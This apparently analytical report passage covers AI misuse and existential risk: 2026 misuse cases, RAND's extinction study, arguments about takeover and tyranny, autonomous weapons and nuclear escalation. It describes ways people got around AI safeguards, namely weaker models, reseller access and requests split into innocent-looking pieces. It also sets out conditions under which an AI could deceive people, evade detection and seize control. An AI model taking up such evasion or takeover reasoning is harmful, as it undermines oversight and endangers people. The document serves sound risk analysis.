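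### What people were doing with AI in 2026

There is now good evidence that AI makes hacking easier, but much weaker evidence that it makes biological attacks easier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes in detail operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biological research and work on conventional weapons. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

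One group of hackers, whom Anthropic links to Russian intelligence-gathering, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware. When a product had, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the instructions.

Criminals worked in a similar way. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data for ransom, broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another attack, the intruders went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic concludes that individuals now sustain campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. CyberScoop writes that AI has removed the skill advantage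 state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals.

These judgements come from a company's own logs and lack a comparison group, but the pattern is hard to explain unless AI is doing a lot of the work. It is weaker evidence about whether people would use AI to cause mass casualties, because the spies wanted secrets and the criminals wanted money, which would be of little use to them if civilisation collapsed.

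Anthropic describes five cases of biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu. Automatic filters blocked such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used a much stronger model, Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated research could equally help to weaken such viruses.

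Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names partly because it was uncertain of their aims, so the headline is somewhat stronger than the evidence. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says it does not treat the five cases as evidence that biological threats aided by Claude are imminent.

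They are better evidence that people can get around access controls. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to American models, but the operator was back within days.

### Who would want to, and who could

Controlled comparisons would be better evidence of biological uplift than logs are. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites two from 2024, in which some people planned a biological attack with the internet alone and others also had a language model. Neither found a significant difference in how viable the plans were. Both are too old to describe current models, and by 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting signs that their models had become more useful for such work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that an attacker also needs equipment and practical laboratory skill, which a chatbot cannot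 simply provide.

It is also rare for anyone to have both the means and the motive. States have laboratories and trained staff, but they have generally shown little interest in biological weapons because of the weapons' tactical limitations, as Martin notes in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk. For example, an epidemic can spread beyond the enemy's territory. The few groups that want indiscriminate death have usually lacked the skill. AI would be most dangerous here if it gave such a group what states already have, which is why Martin ranks biological weapons alongside cyberattacks as the most worrying near-term weapons risks.

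The possibility of misuse is a reasonable basis for strict safeguards. It does not show that a mass-casualty attack is likely, because nobody knows reliably how many people would try, and AI may also help defenders detect an outbreak or develop a vaccine.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, explains its reasoning in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out.

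They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. They did not count a collapse of society as extinction. They then looked for what would stop each of three dangers that people often call existential from killing everyone.

The team first considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war: a government could give AI a part in launch decisions, false information could mislead the people making those decisions, or an AI system could gain unauthorised control. Any of these could be a calamity, but Vermeer writes that some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads went off. Fires in the most combustible places on Earth would send up less ash than the impact that killed off the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The team "could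 find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", according to the study, which is quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. It thought that near-total lethality might be achievable in principle, but people would isolate themselves, and extinction would then require somebody or something to go after them. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

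The third danger was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The team thought ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could retreat as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for centuries, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". Someone would have to manufacture a few hundred million tonnes of gas without international monitors finding out or anyone stopping them.

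The team also said that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in bringing this about. So the one scenario RAND accepted as a true extinction threat is also the one in which AI's contribution is hardest to identify. This is quite strong evidence that humanity could destroy itself, but weak evidence about AI, since the risk attributable to AI is only what AI adds.

In all three scenarios, the team found that extinction was implausible unless an actor deliberately sought it, and that an AI system seeking it would have to meet four conditions:

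1. It has extinction as its objective.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and can avoid detection.
4. It can keep going without people to maintain it, since killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

The conditions change when a person uses AI to try to end humanity. A head of state may already control some of the physical systems. The objective becomes much rarer, because the person has to want to die along with everyone they know. Any helpers have to want this too, or never find out what they are helping with. Deceiving the engineers and inspectors around a chemical industry for years is much harder than deceiving strangers one at a time, which AI can do at scale. According to Anthropic, over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas on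 a network of dating apps talked to at least 25,000 people, on a service advertised as fully human.

The last condition is the most difficult for the misuse argument. A human attacker would have to survive his own attack, hunt down everyone else, and then die. Otherwise, he would need machines that could kill the remaining people without supervision, and could power and repair themselves. A system that capable is no longer just a tool, so most of the premises of the misuse argument would have to come from the argument about loss of control.

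RAND's three scenarios can't cover everything a very capable attacker might do, and critics have asked why a future AI would limit itself to dangers that people already know about. "Conclusively" is also a demanding standard, so a scenario can fall short of it and still deserve concern. Vermeer says extinction would be very hard to bring about but does not rule it out. He opposes shutting down AI development because people care about its benefits. He instead recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, which would help whether or not AI had any part in an attack.

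### Counting the survivors

The arithmetic behind RAND's scepticism is simple. If a disaster kills a fraction f of 8 billion people, the number of survivors is

8,000,000,000 × (1 − f).

| Share killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999999% | about one |

Killing 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave 800,000 people, and Vermeer puts the minimum needed to revive the species at a few thousand. Each further 9 added to that percentage means killing nine-tenths of the survivors, who will tend to be the hardest people to reach.

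For a disease, f is the share of people it reaches multiplied by the share of those it kills. A pathogen that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a thousand would leave 8 million survivors, and greater lethality could not reduce that number. This is why isolated communities matter so much in RAND's analysis, and why a laboratory result about how deadly a virus is gives only one of the two factors in f.

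The total can also overstate humanity's chances of recovery, which depend on where the survivors are. If the 800,000 were spread evenly, a city of a million would have 100 survivors and a town of 10,000 would have one. The survivors might never find one another. Eight hundred thousand people on a few islands that the disease had missed, with their farms and families intact, would be in a much better position. RAND's team also pointed out that a small remnant would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that an attacker might combine several methods, so that no single one had to be nearly perfect. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a population that can no longer reproduce from one that is already extinct, and say that concluding the first would lead to the second takes further assumptions about biology and the technology that survives.

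### Taking control first

RAND considered how hard it would be to kill everyone directly. Critics who work on existential risk replied that conquerors rarely proceed that way. In 1940, German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. They argued that an AI system that took control of humanity with comparably little violence could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, and that the communities RAND expected to hide from a plague could not hide for thousands of years.

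This is a good objection to RAND's main conclusion if the actor is an AI system that could take and keep control. The question then becomes whether lasting control is feasible, rather than whether killing everyone is. The calculation of how many people would survive matters much less in that case, because it applies to a single attack.

The reply is weaker when the actor is human. A ruler with secure control over everyone has little reason to want everyone dead, and extinction would include the ruler. People who seek power usually want others to rule over. Capable machines might make subjects economically unnecessary, which would remove one reason to keep them alive, but a few people would still remain. A programme of extermination lasting centuries would also need every successor to continue it after its founder died.

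The Dutch surrender shows that a small amount of violence can win control, but it doesn't show whether the winner can keep it permanently. The occupation ended after five years because other countries were still fighting. A world government would have no foreign enemies to remove it, though it could still face rebellion or a split among its own leaders.

So the reply supports the claim that people could use AI to take permanent control of everyone else, which is also an existential threat, but not the claim that they could use it to cause extinction.

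### An AI that obeys

An AI system that ignores instructions is of little use to someone who wants to rule the world. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude from this that work to prevent a misaligned AGI from taking over may raise the risk of misuse. They define AGI more strongly than most writers do, as AI that is much better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. Such a system might take over if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned with the people who control it, they might use it to subjugate everyone else.

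They first call this a dilemma, then argue that it is a tradeoff, since nothing in the idea of alignment makes the conflict inevitable. Much depends on whose goals the system follows. If it follows those of a single company or government, everyone outside that group is at risk. If it gives weight to everyone whose interests matter morally, it should in theory refuse to help one person dominate the rest. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to carry out a dictator's long and complicated plan. However, partial alignment could also leave the risk of a takeover nearly unchanged and still permit one catastrophic act of misuse.

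In practice, they think, the conflict is quite likely. In one common technique, people rate a model's answers, and further training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. Companies use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. But anyone able to retrain the model can apply the same technique with different preferences, and a little further training can undo the harmlessness. Another technique, representation engineering, alters a model's internal activity directly. It can make the model more or less honest, depending on who uses it.

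Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish misuse by users from misuse by designers. Users have to get around the safeguards. Anthropic reports that in one Iranian operation, Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the task into innocent-looking pieces. Designers can train the safeguards away, and a government may be able to coerce them into doing so. Designers are therefore the greater existential worry, but they are also few and easier to watch, at least in a country with independent courts.

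One possible solution is an AI that refuses to take part in tyranny no matter who asks. A sufficiently capable one would probably succeed. However, many safety researchers want AI systems to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct them after a mistake. Anyone who can correct a system's goals can also replace them with worse ones, but a system that resists a dictator's changes may also resist an honest engineer's.

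Alignment research could still be worthwhile, because it may lower the total risk even if it makes misuse more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new technique cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but raises the risk of catastrophic misuse from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. If only one of the two can happen, the total risk falls from 11 per cent to 7 per cent. If the technique instead cut the takeover risk from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, with the same effect on misuse, the total would rise from 4 per cent to 6 per cent. Whether the technique raises or lowers the total risk depends on the starting risks, which nobody knows.

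Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release and checking who the customers are could lower one risk without raising the other. They also favour research on robustness, which makes a model's behaviour more stable under unusual or hostile inputs. They looked at only a few techniques and say the matter is necessarily speculative, so their tradeoff is best treated as a warning about a particular kind of research success, not a measured effect.

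### A tyranny that nobody can end

A permanent worldwide tyranny could be existential even if the population kept growing, because Ord's definition includes an inescapable dystopia. It is less clear whether such a tyranny counts as disempowerment in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, because a few people would still be deciding humanity's future. They acknowledge that their measure of human influence does not specify how that influence is distributed. But if one family ruled forever and nobody else could change anything, it would be odd to say that humanity had kept control of its future.

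The claim that a tyranny would be permanent is difficult to support. Past tyrannies have ended when rulers died, subjects rebelled, soldiers and officials stopped obeying, or foreign armies arrived. AI might weaken each of these checks. Surveillance can expose a rebellion before it starts. If machines do the work of police officers, clerks and engineers, there are fewer people whose refusal to obey would matter. A decisive lead in weapons could remove the threat from foreign armies.

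A ruler might try to fix his goals in an AI system that would outlast him. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would call this "static" alignment, in which a system matches what someone wants now but does not follow later changes of mind. If the ruler's heirs wanted something else, the system would be misaligned with them, and a tyranny that began as misuse would have become a loss of control. If the system instead followed each new ruler's wishes, the regime would again depend on the heirs, and one of them might end it.

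Martin calls this outcome "expansionist stable totalitarianism". In one illustrative scenario, a state with a large lead in AI conquers the rest of the world. In another, a company secretly builds an aligned superintelligence, fears that a rival is about to do the same, and seizes power to prevent it. Martin uses "misuse" for any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions about AI, and rates three broad groups of scenarios.

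| Group | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| War | Moderate | High |
| Permanent totalitarianism | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay (a gradual weakening of society) | High | Low to moderate |

Martin considers war the biggest threat overall, because wars have a long record of destruction and AI could start or worsen one in foreseeable ways. Martin rates totalitarianism low on plausibility because totalitarian states have been rare and most of the scenarios assume that AI gives such states an extreme advantage over others. Martin found no good evidence for that assumption and thinks a mild increase in authoritarianism is more plausible.

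Martin says these ratings come from intuition and judgement, and they are based partly on a 2019 survey in which researchers rated their own confidence at a median of 2 out of 7. The historical argument is also weaker than it looks, because totalitarian states were rare when total surveillance required enormous numbers of informers and clerks, and the claim being tested is that AI changes this. The fact that no tyranny has yet lasted forever is better evidence, but it also comes from a time when surveillance required that many people.

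Anthropic's cases give some idea of how far the cost of surveillance has already fallen. In Mali, a single subscriber, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The operator had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes a dossier on any chosen phone number. Iranian security units used Claude to build tools for identifying people online, and one organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. A contractor, probably working for Chinese state clients, automated daily briefings that scored news and commentary by political sensitivity and catalogued dissidents as threats to stability.

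Anthropic banned the accounts, but too late to have much effect in Mali. The ban stopped further design work but left the surveillance in place, because the platform runs on local computers with other AI models.

This is solid evidence that AI makes repression cheaper, since one consultant could do engineering that would once have taken a team, whose members might have objected or talked to journalists. But it is very weak evidence that AI could make repression permanent. A database of phone calls doesn't enable Mali's government to conquer its neighbours, and a well-informed regime can still lose a war or run out of money. To support the existential claim, someone would have to show that AI could block every way of ending repression at once, across the whole world, and keep them all blocked. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that any argument from concentrated power has to explain why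 the means of correction would fail.

Defences against one kind of misuse can make another easier. In another of Martin's scenarios, democratic countries build a surveillance system because they have good reason to fear terrorists with advanced weapons, and the emergency never officially ends. Decisions about who should have access to AI involve a similar conflict. Publishing the most powerful models makes them available to every violent group and can't be undone, but keeping them private gives a few companies and governments a power that the rest of the world lacks. A policy designed only to stop lone terrorists would favour the almost unlimited control that a would-be tyrant needs.

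## Testing what robots and autonomous weapons add

Two of the four conditions RAND's team set for extinction by AI involve physical machinery. The system would need to control whatever does the killing, and it would have to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. Software can't do either by itself. It can pay people, deceive them or give orders in someone else's name, and it can operate equipment that people have already connected to a network. A robot can lift, cut, drive or shoot without anyone's cooperation. That ability would matter far more if there were no people left to hire or fool. Robots therefore need separate tests as weapons and as workers.

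### A machine that chooses whom to kill

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, according to the UN guidance cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Some such weapons are old, such as the guns on dozens of countries' warships that shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke's chapter on military AI and global catastrophic risk cites a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed systems able to engage targets without an operator.

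Autonomous weapons that target people are newer. In 2021, a UN report suggested that in Libya a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked fleeing soldiers on its own. Activists say that armed forces have deployed drones capable of independent strikes in a few conflicts, but widespread use had not begun by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

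The best-known ethical objection is about responsibility. Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes a wedding convoy for a column of troops. The commander didn't pick the target, the programmer didn't foresee the mistake, and nobody can punish a drone. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that such a killing might leave neither the human nor the machine responsible, a problem now called the "responsibility gap". Müller replies in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that it isn't clear these weapons make prosecution harder, since machines can keep digital records. Those records would help investigators find out what happened, but they would help less in deciding whom to blame if everyone had followed the rules.

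Other critics appeal to dignity. They hold that letting a machine kill someone wrongs that person even if the attack is lawful, because no human decided to end that life.

A third group of critics doubts that autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war. These laws require armies to distinguish combatants from civilians, use force only when militarily necessary and keep it proportionate. Müller now sees this as more of a technical issue, which engineers and armies must solve before they use the weapons. His view is more convincing for distinction than for proportionality, because good sensors are not enough to weigh the military value of a bridge against the lives of the people crossing it.

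Another worry is that governments will resort to force more easily if they risk fewer soldiers and expect nobody to be held accountable. Müller points out that remote-controlled weapons already allow this impunity. Some defenders of autonomous weapons say that robots might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers. Müller thinks the main threat is the use of these weapons in conflicts between unequal sides, or by criminals and other non-state groups.

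These objections concern grave wrongs, and most apply in full to a single unlawful death. None implies that the killing would continue until nobody was left. Maas and colleagues observe that the debate has mostly been about what kind of weapon this is, and much less about how many people it could kill. Only the worry that these weapons make it easier to resort to force points to a larger catastrophe, because every additional war between major powers could turn nuclear.

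### The arithmetic of a swarm

A swarm is a large group of drones that coordinate. Maas and colleagues ask whether swarms could cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions within minutes to several years. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as that minimum. They conclude that swarms are unlikely to reach even this threshold in the near future.

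The case for greater concern comes from Anthony Aguirre, now executive director of the Future of Life Institute. He estimated that a "slaughterbot", a small drone carrying an explosive charge, might cost as little as $100. If half the drones failed and delivery systems doubled the price, causing 100,000 casualties would cost

(100,000 ÷ 0.5) × $100 × 2 = $40 million.

A Minuteman III nuclear missile costs $48.5 million with its three warheads. A swarm might therefore cost about as much as a nuclear weapon, and building the swarm would not require uranium or plutonium.

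At Aguirre's rate of $400 per casualty, and assuming that every casualty dies, killing a million people would take 2 million drones and $400 million, which many governments could afford. Killing all 8 billion people would take 16 billion drones and $3.2 trillion, assuming that the last survivors were as easy to find as the first victims. People bought about 5 million consumer drones in 2020, and producing 16 billion at that rate would take 3,200 years.

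The procurement barrier that Maas and colleagues describe has weakened. They cite a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade, and treat the small military market as a sign that swarms on this scale would be hard to procure. That forecast was far too low, since both armies in the Ukraine war have used small attack drones in huge numbers. Most of those drones have human pilots, but factories that can make piloted drones can also make autonomous ones.

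Other barriers have weakened less. Tiny drones have too little power, range and payload to do much more than reconnaissance. An attacker would have to move millions of larger drones within range of people in several parts of the world, and a terrorist group would struggle to prepare this unnoticed. States that want to threaten mass killing often have nuclear weapons already. The researcher Alexey Turchin thinks swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if several conditions were met at once, including extremely cheap drones, weak defences and armed forces that planned to use swarms strategically. Even then, he doubts they would become an existential risk.

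Drones could also spread a pathogen, though the death toll would depend mostly on the pathogen. They could attack nuclear power plants, but an attacker would not necessarily need autonomous weapons to do this. Maas and colleagues leave open whether a government could use swarms for mass repression or genocide. This possibility is the most closely connected to an existential outcome, because past tyrannies have sometimes ended when soldiers refused to fire, and an autonomous weapon has no conscience that would make it refuse. For the outcome to be existential, however, a tyrant would also have to block every other way of ending the regime.

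### Two more years of talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such negotiations, and no major military power led the effort. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

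The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers the technology. On 21 November 2026, the members agreed on a compromise under which a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028.

The members left open whether the text will be legally binding, and the experts still have to write the substantive rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that people might view it either positively or negatively. Both reactions are fair, because the experts now have a deadline for producing a text, but the countries that most want freedom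 to develop these weapons can still block a treaty.

ABC News reports that Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups have framed the issue of AI weapons as an "existential debate". They want governments to act before the weapons become too common to regulate easily. The difficulty of regulating them later is a good reason to act soon, whether or not they could end humanity.

A rule about weapons that select and engage targets might do little about the greater danger from programs used to warn a president of incoming missiles. These programs don't attack anything, so they may fall outside the UN's definition of autonomous weapons.

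### Six routes to a nuclear mistake

Maas and colleagues think AI used around nuclear weapons has a much higher potential for global catastrophe than swarms do. The US nuclear war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. More recent studies suggest that smoke from 100 nuclear bombs dropped on cities and industrial areas could damage harvests enough to put 2 billion people at risk of starvation, although some scientists dispute the climate models.

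A nuclear war can start in four ways. A state may escalate intentionally because it expects to gain, or inadvertently because it has acted on wrong information. A third party may trigger a war between two others, which is called catalytic escalation. Human and machine failures may together cause an accidental launch, without any properly informed decision. Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could make one or more of these more likely.

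| Where AI comes in | What could go wrong | Does it take robots? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch decisions | A system with authority to launch, or to choose targets, acts on a false alarm | No |
| The pace of a conflict | Leaders have less time to check a warning, or rush because they overestimate the enemy's AI | Not necessarily |
| Supporting systems | A failure spreads from a power grid, an intelligence network or a vehicle that carries warheads | Sometimes |
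| Information | False or confusing reports mislead leaders, perhaps because a third country planted them | No |
| Cyberattacks | An intruder disrupts nuclear command, or one side mistakes an attack on ordinary systems for an attempt to do so | No |
| The balance between nuclear forces | Drones that track submarines make a first strike look feasible | Usually |

Handing launch decisions to a machine is the most familiar of these, but few states seem to want it. Senior American defence officials have said that a human will always be part of the decision, and Chinese military AI programmes did not appear to focus on automated launch when Maas and colleagues were writing. However, the Soviet Union set a precedent late in the Cold War when it built Perimeter, a system that could launch the Soviet arsenal semi-automatically, with a few human operators still involved, if sensors detected a nuclear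 attack and contact with the Kremlin was lost.

Maas and colleagues found no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons, but that finding needs updating. The Russian-linked hackers whom Anthropic caught used AI agents for much of their work. No one has reported that these hackers targeted nuclear command, but states now have the tools and are willing to use them.

*Converging Risks*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in May 2026, focuses on how people respond to the output of AI systems. It describes four mechanisms that can reinforce one another: misinterpretation, shorter decision times, escalation from one kind of conflict to another, and irreversible actions. For example, even with every machine under human authority, an early-warning program might wrongly report an attack because of faulty data. Officers who can't see how it reached that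 conclusion, and have only minutes to check, might then order a conventional strike on an enemy command centre that also controls nuclear forces. The enemy could take this as the start of a nuclear attack.

The usual safeguard is to keep a human in the loop. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of an American attack was false. FAS doubts that human oversight will always work so well. People under time pressure tend to defer to a machine that seems authoritative, and they may lose the skill to check its work if they rarely need to. They can also ignore a correct warning because an earlier one was wrong.

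This is a plausible account of how AI could raise the risk of nuclear war, but it doesn't show by how much. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the evidence is thin and recommends war games to improve it. Its researchers consulted more than 300 people in workshops. The project had funding from the Future of Life Institute, whose founder publicly criticised the outcome in Geneva. AI could also prevent some mistakes, since a better warning system might not have produced the false alarm that Petrov had to overrule.

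A higher risk of nuclear war is also not the same as an equally higher risk of extinction. RAND's team expected some people to survive even a full nuclear exchange, and Maas and colleagues cite analyses that reach a similar conclusion for disasters that kill more than 99.99 per cent of people, along with the reply that the survivors might decline slowly or rebuild a much worse society. The existential risk that AI adds by this route is

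(chance of nuclear war with AI − chance without AI) × chance that such a war is existential.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI raised the chance of nuclear war this century from 10 to 15 per cent, and that one such war in a hundred would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. AI would then have added 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 percentage points, to the existential risk, though the increased chance of nuclear war would still be a terrible result.

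Most of this addition would come from software. Robots matter most to the balance between nuclear forces, because tracking a submarine requires equipment in the water, and even drones sent only for surveillance could look like preparation for an attack. As weapons, robots mostly magnify existing risks, chiefly war and tyranny. They create a new way to commit mass murder, but it is not yet credible that they could be used to kill everyone.

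### Who would repair the power lines

FAS writes that a powerful rogue AI "would not need to build 'robot armies' from scratch" to become dangerous. It could break into computers, acquire money, copy itself and manipulate people. To illustrate the consequences, the think tank compares such an AI to two things that replicate without human control: NotPetya, malware that caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, and the virus behind the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost more than $10 trillion.

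NotPetya could spread only through computers that people kept switched on, and the virus needs living hosts. An AI system that killed everyone would likewise lose the people who kept it running, unless machines could take over their work.

That work is extensive. AI systems need a lot of electricity and fast data connections, and disruption to either can disable them. Power stations need fuel or spare parts, and power lines need repair after storms. Data centres need cooling and new chips. Chip factories need very pure materials and extremely precise machinery made in other factories. All of these depend on mines, refineries and transport, which need repairs too.

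An AI system could run for some time on stockpiles. If 5 per cent of its working chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, the share still working after n years would be 0.95^n: about 60 per cent after 10 years, 36 per cent after 20 and 8 per cent after 50. This failure rate is invented. In most places, the electricity supply would probably fail much sooner. A few solar panels might keep a small system running for years, but that system could not build replacements for them.

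By 2026, robots were far from being able to do all this. The typical industrial robot was still a scripted factory arm, although Müller noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that engineers were increasingly using AI in robots, including humanoid ones, mainly for sensing and motion control. Experts disagreed about how long it would take to build a car that can drive itself anywhere, and even about whether someone had already done it. Driving is a single job, done mostly on roads built for it, whereas repairing a flooded substation or a broken pump in a mine involves less predictable conditions and a wider range of tools.

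This kind of independence depends on whether machines can do every essential job, including repairing one another, so the number of robots sold is a poor measure of it. If keeping the system running required 1,000 kinds of task and robots could do 990 of them, leaving any one of the other ten undone might still stop it.

This dependence is a strong objection to the specific claim that an AI system will soon kill everyone on purpose and carry on without them. A system capable of planning human extinction would presumably take the dependence into account. Even the instrumental convergence argument supports the objection, because if most goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on, they also give it a reason to keep alive the people who supply its electricity.

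But an AI system's dependence on people doesn't protect them if the system fails to plan ahead. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 pursued their tasks recklessly, and a more capable system might do irreversible damage in the same way, without considering who would maintain it afterwards. An agent might also have a goal that it can achieve quickly, after which it no longer needs electricity. Dependence also doesn't protect people from someone who uses AI to end humanity and doesn't care what happens to the machines.

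It also gives little protection against permanent disempowerment. An AI system that controlled people's money, food and information could have them maintain the power stations for it. People would still have important leverage, since they could refuse to work or cut the power, but their ability to use it would depend on how well they could organise under surveillance.

Time is the other limitation, because a system that needs people now could use them to build robots to replace them. Companies might also build such robots anyway for ordinary commercial reasons. AI could speed up the design, but factories take time to build, and engineers have to test machines in the physical world. Nobody can say with confidence how many years this will take.

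Robots that could maintain themselves and all the industry they depend on would raise existential risk directly, rather than only magnifying another danger. An AI system could then survive human extinction, and people could no longer stop it by refusing to work. Early signs would include power stations, mines and chip factories that run for years without human repairs, which would be much stronger evidence than a humanoid robot that can dance on a stage.

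## Deciding when a societal harm counts as existential

Most of the harms that AI ethicists study, such as biased decisions and lost work, could not kill everyone. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that these harms could still lead to an existential catastrophe, either by accumulating until society collapses or by slowly depriving people of influence over society. If they are right, deciding whether a societal harm counts as existential requires considering what it could lead to.

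### Many small harms and one trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two causal routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that wear down society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must be "a single decisive event".

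In her account, a disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connected systems and grows as its effects reinforce one another. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further. Past some threshold, a modest shock can bring down the whole system.

Several problems might together leave a society unable to survive a shock before anyone notices the danger. For example, suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 100 units, and five separate problems each reduce that capacity by 15. It can now absorb only 25, so a shock of 40 that it would once have survived overwhelms it. Anyone who examined just one of the problems would have found a loss of 15, which would not have seemed like an emergency.

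Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses financial crises as her main example. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules until reserves fell past a tipping point. Central banks now run stress tests to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks researchers need comparable ways to measure how vulnerable societies are to AI.

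She adds that the precautionary principle, which tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm, may not help. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge each decision separately or all of them together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new use of AI carries an independent one-in-10,000 chance of disaster. A careful regulator might approve every one, but after 1,000 approvals the chance of at least one disaster would be

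1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5 per cent.

Kasirzadeh's thought experiment, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, personalised propaganda and fake recordings have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

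Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, while errors in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Most of the damage comes from interactions between the harms, because each one removes something that people would have used to repair another. Distrust, for instance, is much more dangerous during a blackout, when people need to cooperate. A society could plausibly collapse this way, but this doesn't explain why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed.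 Interconnection explains how a collapse could reach everyone, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. COVID-19 is an awkward example for her, since the world recovered from most of the disruption. The scenario better supports a weaker version of her idea that she also mentions, accumulative catastrophic risk.

### Whether any bad trend could qualify

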